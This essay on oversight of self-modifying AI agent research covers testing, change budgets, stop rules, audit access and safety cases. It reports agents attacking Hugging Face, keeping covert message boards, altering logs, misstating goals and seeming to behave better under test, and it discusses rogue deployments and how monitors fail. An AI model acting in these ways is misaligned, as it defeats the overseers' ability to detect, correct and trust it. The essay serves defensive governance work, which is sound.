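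Staff could also test the agents as a group by running 300 tests a day, each on an agent picked at random from all 200. This would cut the total to 18,000 tests, but it would only put an upper bound on the average failure rate. An agent that failed every time would add just half a percentage point to that average, and there is a 22% chance that a day's tests would miss it entirely. Testing every agent at least once a day would catch an agent that always fails, but not one that fails in a tenth of cases.

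Revising objectives less often reduces the number of tests without any assumption about how agents behave. If each agent changed its objective every ten days, the project would need 360,000 tests. If a failure rate of up to 5% were acceptable, each revision would need 59 tests, or about 708,000 in total on the original schedule, but reviewers seem unlikely to accept that rate for a capable model.

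### Limits on change

Testing can't keep up with unlimited revision, so the safety protocol has to limit revision. Sheth and colleagues propose a budget for how fast a system may change, or how much it may change in one step. A speed budget is easy to set from the number of reviewers. Two people each working eight hours a day could read 96 revisions a day at ten minutes each, so each of the 200 agents could revise itself about every other day.

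The size of a change is harder to measure. Counting altered words doesn't work, because adding "not" can reverse an objective. Small changes also add up. An agent allowed to replace 5% of its objective each day could replace all of it in 20 days. Tallam thinks this accumulation is the main danger with self-modifying agents, since every step can look reasonable by itself. Staff should therefore compare each version with the last one reviewers approved, as well as with the previous day's.

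*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a design that limits the content of goals. The agent has five layers of goals, from a fixed safety constitution at the top to the current task at the bottom, and lower layers may narrow the higher ones but not override them. The agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself if the change

- stays inside an agreed range of goals;
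- adds no permissions;
- has a measurable test of success;
- has a limit on time or budget;
- can be undone.

The owner has to approve any change to the agent's founding mission, its degree of autonomy or its effects on the outside world.

A project that fully adopted this design would no longer be doing open-ended goal revision, which would be a good outcome for many projects. A team that needs open-endedness could instead use a movable boundary, where the agents explore freely inside an approved range and stop at its edge until reviewers extend it. The company in the example project would probably object that the most interesting goals lie outside any range its reviewers would think of. The agents could still propose such goals, but they would have to wait for approval before acting on them.

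### When a project needs re-approval

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes between refining a task and changing the goal. An agent told to fix a login fault is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but its governing objective has changed without permission if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. This distinction works when there is an assigned task to compare with. The example project has none after the first day, so the protocol needs to rely on events that staff can recognise without judging what the agent is actually trying to achieve.

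A fresh decision, from whoever approved the project, should be necessary when

- an objective goes outside the approved range;
- the system gains a tool, connection, password or permission;
- the system's scoring, or the tests that decide which changes it keeps, are altered;
- the system's weights change, or it switches to a different underlying model;
- the failure rate on the fixed tests rises above an agreed level;
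- the system gets past any containment barrier, even without reaching the outside;
- the approval reaches its end date.

A change of model is easy to overlook. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent that can choose its own model provider could change its abilities, its costs and how readily it refuses requests through an ordinary-looking edit to its settings. Hope's designers therefore treat the choice of model as a change that needs auditing.

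Saved information can also gain influence over an agent without changing. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and concluded that safe material often becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its origin justified. For instance, a remark from a web page might be harmless in an agent's notes but dangerous as a standing instruction. They recommend checking safety when the agent saves such a change and again when it uses it. A protocol could treat any move from notes to instructions as a change to the objective.

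If reviewers refuse to let a changed system continue, the team has to go back to an approved version. Tallam's experiment suggests that the team should restore the system's memories, tools and weights along with its written objective. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether such repairs last once a system starts adapting again, so the team should repeat the fixed tests both before and after the restart.

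### Who may stop a run, and what happens if nobody answers?

Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run without asking the project's leaders. Hope's software handles an emergency stop command before the agent sees it, then shuts down every process. The agent also cannot control its own spending limit. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which it resisted a shutdown, but this evidence comes from one agent whose operators had little reason to stop it permanently.

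Staff who have the power to stop an activity also need to know when to use it, and OpenAI has adopted a rule for this. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

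The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. But the two periods together could let an agent run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. At the average rate of the attack on Hugging Face, it would take about 290 actions in that time. An hour may be acceptable for an agent that is still inside several barriers, but far too long for one that has reached the weights. For the most serious alerts, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

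The rule also wouldn't help staff who are confident but wrong, as OpenAI's responders were in June when they let the hacking test continue. A protocol can guard against this by listing events, such as an agent gaining administrator rights, that require a pause whatever the explanation.

The remaining case is an alert that nobody answers. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown would cover this, but a secure facility could set a stronger default by stopping every run at the end of each shift unless a named person has checked the latest results and renewed the run. A sleeping engineer or a failed paging system would then delay the project somewhat, but would not leave 200 changing agents unsupervised.

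### When staff can no longer explain the work

A project can pass its tests and raise no alerts while the people in charge gradually lose track of what it is doing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose stopping work when this happens. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that approval of that work means nothing if the person approving it doesn't understand it.

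In a comprehension audit, auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without warning the team. They then call the responsible staff to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to catch up on the work. The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Together they must know every important aspect of the work, but no one person has to know all of it.

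If the team fails, it pauses development of that work, and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. The same pauses apply if the meeting doesn't take place in time. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Individual staff are not supposed to be penalized for a poor result, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

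The auditors can rely on samples. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance, so Bodkin and colleagues would also pick out work that shows signs of too little human review.

The audits are still a proposal, and a skilled team might pass one by being persuasive. They also leave a larger gap for research on goal revision. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. The team in the example project could pass by explaining how the revision program works, what each agent did and how the tests turned out, even if it couldn't explain why one agent had given up chemistry for cryptography. A stricter audit for such projects could require the team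 to predict, before each round of tests, how a few of the revised agents will behave, and pause the run if the predictions are no better than guesses.

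## What would outside auditors need to see?

Even if a company follows every rule in its safety protocol, outside auditors can't confirm this from the company's claims alone. How much they can verify depends on what the company lets them see. They can learn different things from the system's answers, internals, training records and logs, and from the company's staff and computing records.

### What each kind of evidence can show

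Auditors who can only send a system messages and read its replies have black-box access. They can prove that the system is able to do something harmful by getting it to do so once, but they can't prove that it is unable to, because they may not have found the right request. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, add that auditors can try only a limited number of inputs and that their assumptions influence which ones they choose. If they test the version sold to customers, its safety filters may also hide what the model can do.

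An agent's answers are even less informative about its goals. When asked its objective, an agent may repeat the goal written in its instructions while pursuing something else, as some models did when Menon and colleagues switched their written goal. Reading the agent's reasoning helps but can also mislead. When Anthropic revised its explanation of its models' intrusions, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The new explanation also drew on the models' internal activity.

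White-box access lets auditors examine that activity directly. They can also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether it can do something it refuses to do. The simplest white-box check is to compare a fingerprint of the weights with that of the approved version. But no method can reliably identify a model's goals from its internals. In the example project, the fingerprint could also match on day 60 even if every agent had a new objective in its text files. The auditors would therefore also need those files and the agents' tools and code.

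Training records show what the developers rewarded, but not what the model learned from those rewards. OpenAI, for instance, found that a training run had rewarded cheating when it reviewed its own records. Logs show what a system did, provided they are complete.

Staff can tell auditors things that nobody wrote down. When Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine researchers for their investigation at OpenAI, several mentioned that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the dates under investigation. Employees can be mistaken, loyal or worried about their jobs, so interviews are most useful for deciding where to look.

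Computing records can expose work that appears in no log. On the earlier assumptions, the example project's 200 agents would use about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a day. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The agents would then need

4 × 10²⁰ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1,000,000 chip-seconds

or about 278 chip-hours a day, a little under 12 chips running around the clock. If the power meters showed 14 chips at full load, about 58 chip-hours a day would be unexplained, enough to run some 40 more agents. The comparison is rough, because a chip's useful output depends on how engineers run the model. With a 5% margin of error, auditors could miss ten extra agents, and a discrepancy would not tell them what the extra work was.

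### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't define "appropriate". In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe each level corresponds to a phrase in the code.

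| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the code | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
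| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

If evaluators know how the company trained the model, what it found in its own tests and which safeguards it uses, they can concentrate on what the company missed. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, since evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and check whether they misunderstood it.

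The length of access is a separate matter. Evaluators may get no time with a model before its release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or find out why a test failed.

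Researchers disagree about the boundaries between the levels. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but put retraining in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access. The difference matters for security because an auditor who is allowed to retrain a model can change it.

The example project would need AL3 because its reviewers would have to rely on the audit to decide whether the run could continue, and because nobody could predict what the agents would become. But AL3 would probably not be enough. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, mostly around a product's release, and the company in the example never plans to release anything. Its auditors would also need a continuous record of what the agents did and how they changed.

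### Four levels of assurance

Even full access doesn't guarantee a trustworthy conclusion, because a company could give auditors every detail of the wrong model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level depends largely on how much the auditors have to take on trust.

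1. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. This is the peak of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading AI developers.
2. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company, including those from internal use. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
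3. At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures, but cannot yet exclude serious deception.
4. At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

An audit at AAL-1 can be quite wrong if the company is dishonest about something the auditors couldn't see, such as which version of the model they were testing. AAL-2 makes this deception harder, but a determined company could still mislead the auditors.

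Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials. These levels are hard to reach because auditors would have to rule out deception by establishing that the model they are shown is the one in use, that the logs are complete and that no computers are missing from the inventory. They would need measuring equipment that the company could not tamper with, attached to machines whose design the company regards as secret. Cryptography may eventually help by letting a company prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the model. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves, which process data without exposing it, require all parties to be online at the same time.

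Based on risk alone, the example project should have AAL-3 or higher, because it would run in Tier 4 and the company would have a commercial reason to play down bad results. Since AAL-3 isn't available, a regulator could either prohibit the project or accept AAL-2 and strengthen it where possible.

The second option is fairly reasonable, because a purpose-built facility is much easier to check than a whole company. It has one building, a known number of chips and a single project. The auditors could install their own power meters and network recorders before the run began, which would be far harder in a company's ordinary data centres. They still couldn't rule out a secret project at another site, so someone would have to examine the rest of the company too.

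### The investigation at OpenAI

An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a practical test of audit access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI initially invited them for two days, but they spent six days on site over three visits because the first sets of records left questions open.

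Auditors should write the search that selects the transcripts themselves, because a company that picks the sample can distort the findings without intending to. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and then reported that the collection was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit.

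The team also had a good way to check for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although many individual transcripts had small parts missing. The check is fairly sensitive. If 3% of messages came from agents outside the collection, the chance of tracing all 100 would be

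0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing them could reveal an accidental omission, but not a company that had removed the same agents from both.

The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the test had contributed. The scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, how good OpenAI's safeguards were or whether its own investigation was adequate. Those would be among the first things to ask about the example project.

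The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This left them able to read what the model had done, but not to test whether it would do it again under different conditions.

The team also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, or roughly 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript and nearly 100 working years for all of them. The team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports and made errors that people sometimes took a while to catch. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. Nothing suggests that this biased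 the results, but auditors would be better off also using a second model from another developer, running on computers inside the facility.

OpenAI paid the investigators no fee. It gave them computing credits, of which they estimate they used about $400,000, and raised their usage limit tenfold during the work. The credits could only be used to analyse OpenAI's own records, so they were more like a loan of equipment than a payment. But the investigators could not have done the job without them, so how thorough they could be depended on how much computing OpenAI chose to provide.

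OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this claim, but METR is risking its reputation by making it.

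A footnote about incentives may be the most useful passage for anyone designing an audit rule. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These concerns influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. If careful people with no fee at stake felt this pressure, other auditors will too as long as companies can decide whether to let them in.

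The agents had altered some of the records the investigators relied on. A secure facility should therefore copy every log in real time to equipment the AI system cannot reach or change. METR likewise argues, in an October entry in its *Updates*, that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### METR's other assessments

Before the OpenAI investigation, METR assessed four companies at once, from February 16 to March 16, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",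 a group of agents running without human knowledge. Auditors who had tested only the released products could hardly have reached that conclusion, because it concerns models and monitoring that customers never see.

The publication terms were also somewhat better. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

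METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate intrusions by Anthropic's models looks stronger than the OpenAI arrangement. It runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days, and both sides can agree to extend it. According to Anthropic's announcement, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. There is no known report from this investigation. METR's *Updates* list had none by November 5, but the list is incomplete and also omits the four-company report.

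METR has also published a study, done inside Anthropic, of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

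Deeper access made that estimate better informed but harder for the public to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

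Private access exposed one discrepancy. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report was not false, but an auditor who read only that would have missed how close the company was to its own limit.

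Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Auditors who stay for months can notice things they would not have known to ask for. They may also come to see the company's problems as its staff do, which is a good reason to rotate them.

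Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, doubts that the field is ready for audits at all. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor would therefore be using one expert judgement to endorse another. This is a strong objection to certifying a system as "safe", but a weaker one to auditing narrower claims, such as that no agent gained a new network connection without approval, or that staff tested every revision before it ran. As far as possible, a safety protocol should consist of claims like these, which auditors can check.

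### Giving access without leaks

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, many of them evaluators or security specialists, and rated seven kinds of access against the main risks. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Read-only access to the weights carried a high risk of theft. Sending queries and reading test results were the least risky overall, but no kind of access was free of risk. The ratings are indicative, since some of the threats are hypothetical and companies disclose few incidents. The framework does not cover access by government regulators. Google supported the project.

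The safest arrangement is to bring the auditors to the data. They would leave their phones and laptops outside and work inside the secure facility on its computers, which would have no way to export files. Many white-box methods don't require auditors to hold the weights, because they can send requests through a controlled interface that runs the analysis and returns only the result. If auditors need to retrain the model, they can use a disposable copy on an isolated machine, and staff can then erase the copy under the auditors' supervision. This would keep the most dangerous kind of access away from the running system.

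Each auditor should have a personal account that records every session and expires automatically. Hurel and colleagues stress expiry because forgotten accounts and stolen passwords increase the risk from every other kind of access. However, the company should not be able to learn from the session records which problems the auditors suspect, because it could then prepare its answers. A separate security team could hold the records and open them only after an alert.

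Disclosure can happen in stages. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report could go to the company's board and sometimes a regulator, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. This would have helped with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because a regulator could have examined the evidence that competitors were not allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. In an audit of AI systems, that seems a poor substitute for reading the originals, unless the auditors can check a random selection of the summaries against them.

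Auditors need checking too. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting them, assessing their security before giving them access, and requiring them to report breaches and destroy data when the work ends. Two incidents at METR show why. METR (2026) reports that in one of them, in March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A researcher had stored the key on a personal cloud computer running an AI-written program whose login check had failed. METR didn't notice at first because its own experiments use so much computing, and it received no bill because the credits were free.

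In May, attackers in a different campaign against METR tried to trick staff and systematically searched its public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route to unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been in that database. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

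METR's practice of separating data by sensitivity limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to confidential material. It worked less well in May, because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public systems and made its credentials expire sooner. Even so, an organisation that audits several AI companies is an attractive target, and few nonprofits could protect their offices as well as a Tier 4 facility. For the example project, the transcripts should therefore stay at the facility when the auditors leave with their conclusions.

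These precautions mostly guard against people, but in research on goal revision, auditors also have to guard against the system they are examining. Its logs could contain text that an AI analysis tool would treat as instructions, so such tools should be able to write a report and nothing else. Like staff, auditors who talk to the agents should have no power to release them or change their permissions.

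### When the system changes during the audit

The example project would go through 5,600 revisions during an audit of 20 working days, or four weeks. If the auditors tested a different version every day, they could never repeat a surprising result, but if they tested only the first version, their findings would soon be out of date.

Outside auditors need a fixed copy of every agent and a view of later changes. On the first day, the facility should freeze a complete copy of each agent, including its notes and tools, and record the copy's fingerprint in the audit report. The auditors can run their slower tests on these copies while a read-only feed shows them each new revision. They should then repeat a few tests, without notice, on randomly chosen current agents to check whether the first results still hold.

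Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also recommend occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fast. In the example project, a finding that the building has no outside network connection might remain valid until someone alters the wiring, while a finding that an agent refuses harmful requests might remain valid for a day.

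The auditors' access also has to change with the system. If the agents gain a tool, the auditors need its logs and a chance to test it before the agents use it. If the company switches models, the auditors need white-box access to the new one, because a method calibrated on the old model's internal activity may not work on it. The company should agree to these extensions before the run begins. At OpenAI, the investigators got the records they were missing only because the company chose to invite them back.

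Auditors would also need access to old versions of the agents. If the example project's agents change only their text files and code, and these take up a megabyte per version, storing all 12,000 versions would take 12 gigabytes plus the space for one copy of the weights. Auditors could then restore any agent and test it again, though it might not behave exactly as it did before. Keeping a dangerous model for this purpose carries some risk, and OpenAI's decision to lock away the model behind the Hugging Face attack was a sensible precaution. But a facility could split the key to such a model between the company and the auditors, so that neither could run it alone.

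## Who would review the safety protocols, and with what powers?

Auditors can find out what a system did and whether a facility works as its owners describe. Someone then has to use those findings to decide whether a project may start and, later, whether it may continue.

### From submission to closure

The company would first send the review body its safety protocol and a safety case. The example project would be in Tier 4, so its protocol would need to contain:

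- the scientific question, and the reason a weaker model or a fixed range of goals could not answer it;
- the model's fingerprint, its capability test results, and the tools the agents start with;
- the parts of themselves the agents may rewrite, the approved range of objectives, and the maximum number of revisions a day;
- a plan of the test environment, showing every connection and anything that two barriers have in common;
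- the tests that staff repeat after each revision, with the failure rate that counts as too high;
- the events that stop the run, the people who may stop it, and what happens if nobody answers an alert;
- the events that require re-approval, and the date when approval ends;
- the records that auditors can see, and where the company stores them;
- the people responsible, with their training and financial interests;
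- what will happen after day 60 to the agents, their saved versions and their discoveries.

Staff at the review body would send back incomplete protocols without judging them. Reviewers would read the complete ones and ask questions. METR carried out a voluntary version of this stage for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. It then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls, and METR could not publish the checklist replies. A compulsory review should get all answers in writing, because the company may later have to show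 that it kept to them.

The reviewers could then approve the protocol, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse it. An inspector should be able to check every condition. In the example project, the reviewers might allow only 20 agents for the first ten days, or make the company replace a password system that two barriers share.

Before the first run, an inspector would compare the finished facility with the plan. During the run, inspectors would read logs and visit unannounced. They would also try to defeat the controls, because a company may not know where its own monitoring fails. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reported that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

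If each approval lasted ten days, the example project would need an initial approval and five re-approvals. Each approval would lapse unless the reviewers renewed it, so a late decision would halt the agents.

When the project ended, the company would account for every copy of the agents, and an inspector would check that none was still running. Reviewers would decide which saved versions the facility keeps and which discoveries may leave it. The review body would then publish a summary, including any breaches, for reviewers of the next project.

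### One claim from a safety case

The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that each operator should have to show with evidence that its platform was safe.

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until reviewers can check each of them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses this structure. Its argument about misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Four arguments support this claim, but the conclusion of each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger claim if they would not all fail for the same reason, so reviewers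 should examine that assumption closely. For instance, a model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine more than one of the four arguments.

The safety case for the example project might claim that an agent in complete control of its own computer still cannot reach another run or anything outside the facility. The evidence would include an inspector's survey of the wiring and an exercise in which skilled attackers start with full control of one machine. Suppose they make 40 independent attempts, each lasting a day, and all fail. The reviewers could then be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 7.2%, because

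(1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

But if an agent had control of its machine on each of the project's 12,000 agent-days, a 7.2% success rate would mean about 860 breaches. Showing by this method alone that the expected number was below one would take roughly 36,000 failed attempts. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on how the facility is built, such as the absence of cables that an agent could use to send data out. The attacks are still worth making because they may reveal a connection that nobody knew about.

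The agents' memory should worry the reviewers most. The attackers would test the facility before the run, but by day 60 an agent could have inherited two months of notes on how the machines respond. The reviewers could require the attackers to repeat the exercise before each re-approval, using the current agents' notes. If the company couldn't meet that condition, the claim would hold only for the early part of the run, and the approval should cover only that part.

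A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after engineers had completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the engineers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They left about 40% of the hazards open, and the firm acting as independent adviser failed to examine the work properly.

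### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing example of outsiders judging an AI company's safety case. METR published four of these reviews between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Published | Subject | Main disagreement | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The models might reason towards bad aims without writing it down | Low |
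| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests of the model's aims might miss bad behaviour | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The evidence did not support the conclusion | Very low, on other evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models covered by the August report | The method of assessment | Low |

The first review covered a practice exercise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and graded its own objections by whether they threatened the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of METR's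 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report, and none was serious enough to overturn the conclusion. METR also checked the redactions, found them reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to say more publicly about how it had compared its models' abilities.

In March, METR (2026) was less satisfied with the evidence for Opus 4.6. It had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. But nobody yet knew about the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)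 describes. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the episode shows that a lack of known incidents can provide little reassurance.

The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had used a staff survey to help show that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned changes, but METR did not change its verdict on the evidence in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

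The October review was the most limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. The terms have since improved. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR staff now working inside Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a veto.

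METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews, possibly because the models posed little risk. The May review suggests that METR was not reluctant to refuse. The more important weakness is that nothing depended on the outcome. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for more than two months when METR found the evidence inadequate, and it stayed available. Reviewers of a safety protocol should send back an inadequate case even if they suspect that its conclusion is true. In the example project, they would have no record of public use to rely on.

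The reviews were also slow. The August report described the situation as of July 15, and the October review came out 97 days after that date. On that timetable, the example project would end before anyone had reviewed it.

### How often do experts agree?

Even honest, well-informed reviewers can disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge which of two AI safety proposals experts would prefer. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

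The 77% figure is only a rough guide, because choosing between two proposals is different from deciding whether one protocol is safe enough. But if reviewers disagreed as often about protocols, nearly a quarter of decisions could depend on who made them.

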